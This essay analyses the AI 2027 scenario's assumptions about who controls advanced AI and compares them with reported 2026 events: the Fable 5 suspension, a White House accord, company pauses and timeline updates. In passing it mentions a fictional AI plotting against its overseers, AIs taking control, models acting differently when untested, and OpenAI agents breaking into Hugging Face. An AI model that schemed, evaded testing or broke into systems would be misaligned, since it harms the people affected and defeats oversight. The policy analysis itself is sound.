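The subpoena is the most ordinary part of the story in AI 2027. In September 2026 a House committee voted 19–0 to subpoena Oracle's chairman and chief executive over plans to add $17 billion to a government contract, according to Washington Technology's *House panel subpoenas Oracle heads over VA health record overhaul’s ballooning costs* (2026). In the scenario, OpenBrain and its partner announce their defence contract publicly but don't draw attention to it, according to a note by Kokotajlo and colleagues.

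AI 2027 sets Congress aside as too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed. One angry researcher is enough to inform it. Speed is a harder problem, because the bill has to become law in about two months, but starting earlier helps a great deal. In May, OpenBrain's best AI is Agent-3, which has the wrong goals but isn't yet plotting against anyone. By the time of the October leak in the original story, OpenBrain relies on Agent-4, which is already plotting.

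Deference to the President is the hardest of the three to overcome. He can veto the bill, and two-thirds of both houses would have to vote to override him. By July, 60% of Americans disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve, but people can dislike a company without caring much about it. AI 2027 predicts that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll, partly because the most frightening abilities would stay secret, and partly because an issue's share in that poll is hard to raise. (Climate change had got 1% the month before the prediction was written.) With so few voters putting AI first, few legislators would pick a fight with a president over it.

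A version of AI 2027 in which Congress defies the President has to drop the assumption that OpenBrain can hide the dangers of its unreleased models until October, however capable Congress is. In the original story, the company announces in July that it has achieved AGI and releases a weaker model, Agent-3-mini, but the public still doesn't know what it is holding back. If people found out in June, legislators would have a reason to act while they could still affect the outcome.

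The altered version isn't a better forecast, because it needs six things to happen: the researcher has to talk, the committee has to act, the public has to care, both houses have to pass the bill, the President has to sign it and OpenBrain has to obey. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of all six is about 26%, and 80% seems generous for some of them. The altered version also relies on individual characters in the usual way, since Congress became easy to write about only once the story included a curious chair and a researcher with a grievance.

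### What writing out the steps is good for

Working through multiple scenarios can also reduce overconfidence, as Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993. This is compatible with Tetlock's result, because readers who see several contrasting futures can become less certain of their favourite and may still give each of the others too much weight. They can keep the benefit and avoid most of the error by making their probabilities add up to 100%, including some probability for futures that no scenario describes.

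Governments use sets of scenarios to test policies. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, contains five futures built by combining six major uncertainties in different ways. GO-Science deliberately left out any intervention by the UK government because officials will add their own policies. The omission therefore doesn't reflect how powerful the government is, but a reader who didn't know the reason for it could conclude that the government expects to have no influence over AI.

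The AI Futures Project defends single, detailed stories for another purpose, which is to test policy proposals. It calls this scenario scrutiny. Someone with a proposal should try to write a plausible scenario in which it makes the world better. A proposal that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing is only a minimum requirement. The team compares the test to asking a construction firm for blueprints, which help weed out bad bids but don't guarantee the firm the contract.

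One of the team's examples is a call for "democratic, multinational development" of AI. A scenario built on this appealing idea has to show which countries own the computers, who can give the AI orders and what happens when two members disagree. Another example is the goal of beating China. The AI Futures Project quotes the writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead while China raced to catch up. The United States could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China the technology or simply enjoy the economic growth, and the slogan doesn't help it choose.

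The method also helped the team find a mistake in its own work that it could easily have missed in a short list of recommendations. While writing the story that became AI 2040, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could outperform the best human programmers, but they realised that much of the technology needed to verify such a pause didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and they also changed their real policy priorities.

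This is a strong defence of writing scenarios, but it doesn't make the winner of any particular scenario more likely to win in reality. A general can find the flaw in an invasion plan by imagining a counterattack, even if the counterattack never comes. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges several drawbacks. One is that readers can't tell from a story which parts its author is sure about, since it would be awkward to write that "with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI". The team thinks perhaps the biggest risk is becoming too attached to a single scenario, and it recommends policies that would also work in many others.

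Scenario scrutiny may have its own bias towards certain actors. The team mainly tests whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests, given what everyone else is doing. This test works well for a chief executive who wants to keep his job, but less well for a legislature whose members want different things or a leader who acts on impulse. One reader of the post objected that it fails for people like Donald Trump, and that an insult from Xi Jinping on television could change American AI policy even though no national interest had changed. The team allows for actors who misjudge their interests, as long as the author explains why. But an author who applies the test strictly will tend to fill a story with shrewd, single-minded players, who are good at seizing power.

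### Do the stories help bring about what they describe?

Shortly after AI 2027 came out in April 2025, Huang posted that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately was "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the authors' credentials and detailed narrative would make the events seem inevitable, especially to people who hadn't thought much about AI. She asked why, if the authors didn't want this future, they said so in a footnote instead of showing readers where they could change it. A friend of hers who works in AI safety had found the scenario depressing.

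In the footnote, AI 2027 emphatically denies trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy. This addresses intent, but Huang's main worry was about the scenario's effect, whatever the intent. Kokotajlo gave her a fuller reply, which she described to Jessica. He said he didn't expect the scenario to have that much influence. The team would later offer a positive vision and policy recommendations, which would make more sense to people who understood where the world was heading by default. He also thought that there were "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation was better than asking a few powerful people to use their influence behind the scenes.

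Huang found this reasonable but thought that Kokotajlo underrated his own influence, and that the team could have waited and published everything together. The full positive vision, AI 2040, appeared 15 months after AI 2027. Anyone who read only the first scenario in the meantime saw a committee or the AIs take charge and got little advice about how to prevent either. But waiting until July 2026 would have given the public over a year less warning about events that the team thought might begin in 2027.

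A story could help bring about a concentration of power in at least two ways. Huang points to venture capital, where excitement about a company attracts money, which then helps it win. Investors who expect one AI developer to leave the rest behind have a reason to fund whichever one is ahead, which would make their expectation more likely to come true. Jessica describes how national security officials who have decided that another country wants to escalate interpret everything it does as escalation and respond in kind, and the other country then does escalate. She thinks this is roughly how the early Cold War spiralled. A story about an AI race with China could contribute to that pattern, even one like AI 2027 in which racing ends in disaster.

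The same mechanism could work inside the United States. A president who has read about a chief executive's secret coup may decide to take over the company early, and a chief executive who has read about a president's coup may act first to protect himself. But either could instead support the safeguards in the stories, such as shared logs or outside audits. Either response would make the stories less accurate as forecasts, and it isn't obvious which is more likely.

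An experiment could partly test how much the story form affects readers' judgments. Researchers could ask people how likely they think it is that a president, a chief executive, a committee, Congress or the AIs will end up in control, give them different scenarios to read, and ask again a month later. A control group could read the same arguments without the story. If readers of AI 2027 came to think control by a committee was more likely, and readers of Kastner's story came to think the same of chief executives, while the control group's estimates hardly changed, then much of the effect would come from the story form.

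Most of the evidence about officials concerns who has seen the scenario. Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027, as Axios reported. Almost a million people visited its website in the first few weeks, and members of the AI 2027 team gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI, a company much like the scenario's OpenBrain. That is impressive reach for a forecast by five people, but it doesn't show that anyone in the White House or at OpenAI made a different decision because of it. Better evidence would be a memo, a vote or testimony in which an official cites the scenario as a reason for a decision.

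## How the scenarios' assumptions about control compare with events

The Oversight Committee in AI 2027 forms in October 2027, so events through 2026 cannot show whether the scenario's endings are right. But the committee depends on three earlier conditions that people can already check: one American company is well ahead of the rest, only the executive branch can stop it, and company and government leaders start sharing control.

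### A lead of weeks

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind it at the end of 2025. They seem to be catching up in late 2026, until OpenBrain releases a model ten times cheaper than its last one and pulls away again. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the real race was closer, "more like a 0-2 month lead between the top US AGI companies."

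Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into one capabilities index. In 2026 it counted 17 changes at the top of that index between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model stayed there for about seven weeks. If a rival overtakes a new leader after seven weeks, the leader was at most seven weeks ahead when its model came out, which fits the team's estimate. Where a company replaced its own model, the change doesn't show how far behind its rivals were.

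One reader of the grading doubted that any company was in the lead, because the companies had focused on different things and were ahead in different areas. The reader also asked which company the team thought was ahead, since the post doesn't name one. Which company leads can depend on the test. In July 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3 ranked first on a web development leaderboard but not overall, according to the State of AI Report. In AI 2027, the Chinese company DeepCent is still about six months behind at that point.

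In the scenario, the lead that matters most is in automating AI research, and public releases don't show who has it. A company can use a model in-house for months before selling it, or never sell it. The reader guessed in early 2026 that customers were getting the best coding agents only about a month late, a much shorter delay than AI 2027 had led them to expect. But Anthropic later gave its Mythos model to a small group of users before releasing Fable, a version with more safeguards, to the public. The delay may well grow again as companies start to worry about what their models can do.

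The closest look inside a leading AI company so far came from four researchers at METR, an evaluation organisation, who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a report on 5 November 2026. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. At that speed, a company with a two-month lead is ahead by about four months of progress at the old pace. A small lead becomes a large gap in the same way in AI 2027, though the speed-up there is far greater.

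METR's finding covers one company, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence because publishing it could have helped competitors. If OpenAI and Google have sped up just as much, Anthropic hasn't gained on them. To find out, an outside evaluator would need to test the best unreleased models of several companies on the same tasks at about the same time, then repeat the tests a few months later to see whether a different company was leading or the same one had moved further ahead.

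For now, the assumption of a three- to nine-month lead looks wrong for released models and unproven for unreleased ones. But a short lead wouldn't rule out a single national project. In the scenario with three close rivals, the President merges them into one.

### Who suspended Fable 5

The best test of the government's power to stop a leading company lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

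On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department cited national security authorities and told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff, according to the Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* (2026).

Anthropic chose to suspend both models for everyone, though the government's order did not require it to cut off Americans. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

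The Commerce Department kept the order private, so lawyers had to guess at its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers products with both civilian and military uses, as the most likely basis. The Act lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often sent such letters about selling chips to particular customers in China, but never one that covered every foreign national worldwide. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of this kind.

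The order came after officials learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic says eight other models, some of them much less capable, could produce the same demonstration, but it still trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls.

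A cabinet secretary took Anthropic's newest models off the market within three days of their release, by private letter and without a vote in Congress. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. This is good evidence that the executive branch can stop a company from selling a model.

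The Fable letter is weaker evidence that the executive branch could stop OpenBrain, which uses its most dangerous models for internal AI research and never sells them. The letter could have slowed such research by shutting out foreign employees, much as the security clearances do in AI 2027, but it didn't forbid American staff from using the models or training new ones.

The company's relationship with the government also differed from the scenario. In AI 2027 the President protects the leading company from its rivals, whereas Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after it refused to let its models be used for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Just Security notes that nobody outside the government knew why officials had singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a connection to the dispute.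 A president who can suspend one developer and leave the others alone has some influence over which of them leads, even without a formal role in any of them.

Scott Alexander claims in *Introducing Plan A* that AI 2027 predicted "something like the fight over Fable". A footnote quotes his April 2025 post about what he had learned from the scenario. He expected AI to scare people with hacking before bioterrorism, which would put intense pressure on the government to step in. He thought AI companies would end up "in the same bucket as uranium miners" and Middle Eastern fertiliser factories, rather than being fully nationalised.

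This was a good prediction, since the alarm was about hacking and the government seems to have used a law written for products with both civilian and military uses. The scenario itself fits events less well. Officials in AI 2027 mainly want Agent-2's hacking skills for themselves, and OpenBrain keeps its customers. The other companies' push for regulation also fails in the scenario, whereas in June 2026 a report by Amazon's researchers was enough to set off the suspension, whether or not Amazon wanted that.

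### What Congress, the states and Europe have done

Other bodies have mostly asked questions. Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified on 30 September before the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census, which suggests that Congress hasn't settled which committee should handle superintelligence.

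Real legislators became interested about a year earlier than those in AI 2027. This makes it a little more plausible that Congress will act in time, although legislators haven't yet stopped a company from doing anything.

The Federal Trade Commission is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, one of its officials confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The commission can take companies to court, but the President chooses its members, so even a successful case would be a poor example of anyone outside the executive branch restraining a company.

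California, Illinois and New York have passed laws for developers of the most capable models. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Laws like these could give the public some of the information that only the silo has in AI 2027. That would help people object earlier, though someone else would still need the power to act on their objections.

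The European Union has more of that power than AI 2027 gives it. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information from a company, ask it to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, and fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover if it refuses. In AI 2027, European leaders can only hold summits. But ordering a withdrawal would have little effect on a company that had never released the model in Europe. OpenBrain, for example, could keep Agent-4 in California without losing any European customers.

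The companies have also halted some of their own work. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In September it paused training of its latest models, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

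These pauses are consistent with AI 2027, which is about who could stop OpenBrain from outside, but they count against one of its reasons for expecting trouble. In the scenario, OpenBrain's leaders hesitate to stop Agent-4 because a rival is only two months behind. OpenAI's rivals were probably at least as close, and OpenAI paused anyway. However, it did so after its agents had done things it couldn't easily explain away, whereas OpenBrain's leaders have only circumstantial evidence.

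AI 2027 may also underrate boards of directors, since it leaves OpenBrain's board out of the plot. Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, said in November that there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. He was speaking in a personal capacity, according to Mother Jones. He has also called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. One director's opinion doesn't commit the company, but if the board voted for a pause against the chief executive's wishes and the pause happened, the omission would look like a mistake.

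The strongest evidence against the scenario's view of the executive branch would be a case in which a court, a state or the EU ordered a company that the White House supported to stop using a model internally, and the company obeyed. So far, the executive branch is the only outside body that has taken a leading model out of use, and it was already quarrelling with the company involved.

### The accord and the committee

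On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). It looks like a first step towards the Oversight Committee, since it brings the President and the companies' leaders together to deal with the same danger.

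The main difference is that the accord gave none of its signatories the right to give orders to another company's AIs, whereas in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 the AIs put the committee's orders first. An auditor can report that a company has broken its own rules, but relies on others to act on the report. The accord is also voluntary, and the six companies remain competitors, while the committee in AI 2027 directs a single merged project. If anything, a board committee strengthens the people whom AI 2027 leaves with nothing to do.

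In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the national intelligence director, to lead a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar* (2026). Giving this role to an intelligence chief recalls Aschenbrenner's Project, but unlike the Project, Clayton's force doesn't build the AI itself. Trump had said he would name someone to oversee the accord. If that is Clayton's main task, his authority over the companies depends on promises they can withdraw.

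Outside evaluators have gained closer access to the AIs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed placing them inside the leading companies and committed Anthropic to hosting them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic has since said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers.

Such evaluators could find out whether the people who think they command an AI really do, which AI 2027's committee badly needs to know. An evaluator who worked beside the researchers every day might notice a chief executive's private instructions, or an AI that behaved differently when nobody was testing it. But the evaluators can't tell the AI to stop. They also depend on the company for access, and Mother Jones reports that this makes critics doubt whether METR can act as a check on Anthropic. The November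 report gave those critics an example, because Anthropic decided what the public could read.

The United States and China have agreed to a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The agreement comes earlier than any in AI 2027, where China approaches American diplomats in August 2027 without success and the two countries don't make a deal over AI until 2028. But it is far more limited than the deal in AI 2040, which lets either government block the training of more capable AI. A channel for incidents lets one government warn the other that something has gone wrong, but doesn't give either a say in what the other's AIs do.

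### Influence without a seat

The agreement that followed the Fable suspension may matter more for control than the accord. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. Its staff will work alongside government evaluators before release. It also promised computing power for government research and dedicated teams for "shared government priorities".

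Officials still can't give Claude orders under these arrangements, but they have shown that they can cut off its users. Bove points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that the government's ability to turn off its models at any time could deter investors. Lutnick, probably using the word loosely, wrote that the two weeks of talks had gone into making sure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. A company that fears another letter has a reason to ask officials what they want before it decides how its next model should behave.

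In AI 2027, OpenBrain's contract with the Defense Department does not give the government committee seats at first either. By the end of 2026, the department has only begun to buy more from OpenBrain, quietly and slowly. The lack of such a committee in the real world in December 2026 is therefore no evidence against the scenario. The new arrangements are only weak evidence for it, because governments inspect medicines and aircraft without coming to share control of the companies that make them.

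Anthropic has asked for something closer to that kind of inspection: strong regulation that applies equally to all leading developers, with a durable and transparent process for government involvement. If Congress passed such a law, officials might gain the right to delay a release but not to use the AI. Private bargaining leaves more room for other terms. Just Security warned in June that without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have no option but to issue more one-off private directives.

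A contract that gave officials a vote on training would show that shared control had begun. So would a Spec that put officials' instructions above those of the company's managers. OpenAI and Anthropic publish the documents that guide their models, so outsiders could notice such a change to a Spec, as long as the company trained its in-house models on the published version.

### Back to 2027

The AI Futures Project's grading of its own scenario, AI 2027, is mostly about technology. In February 2026 the project estimated that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The best score on a well-known coding test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. Most of the qualitative predictions were on pace.

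The post doesn't score any prediction about political control, and there was little to score because the chapters on 2025 contain almost nothing about governments. The prediction most relevant to control was the size of OpenBrain's lead, which the team found it had overestimated. The 65% therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of the scenario's account of who gains power.

The pace of events affects who would be in office when the committee is created. AI 2027 came out in April 2025 and sets the committee's creation 30 months later, in October 2027. At 65% of the scenario's speed, those 30 months become about 46 (30 ÷ 0.65), and the committee appears in February 2029, a few weeks after a new president would have taken office. Voters would also have had a presidential election before the committee took charge, not a year afterwards as in the story.

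The team has since moved its forecasts earlier. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the team's timelines had become slightly shorter again by August.

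Five days after the METR report, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Kokotajlo said he was "scared, sad, and angry". The team has been working on ways to slow AI development within the United States, including verified disclosures of how companies allocate their computing power.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks shorter timelines are right but some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He also points out that companies or governments could work together to slow the technology down, which would be a good reason for the forecasts to be wrong.

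In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam makes the more basic objection that benchmarks use tidy tasks that a computer can mark, while real work is messy. In OpenAI's records of its own research, the length of task that its AIs can complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than AI 2027 projected, and the gap is widening. Naam uses little data from Anthropic because it has released less than OpenAI has. METR found its speed-up in Anthropic data that the company has mostly kept private, so the two sides are partly arguing about different companies.

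If the November forecast is right, events would roughly follow AI 2027's original calendar, under the President it originally assumed. The administration that suspended Fable by private letter in June 2026 and signed a voluntary accord in September would have to choose between a committee, a takeover and a slowdown in 2027. Its record so far shows that it is willing both to act alone and to leave the companies in charge of their AIs, but it has not had to do either during an intelligence explosion.
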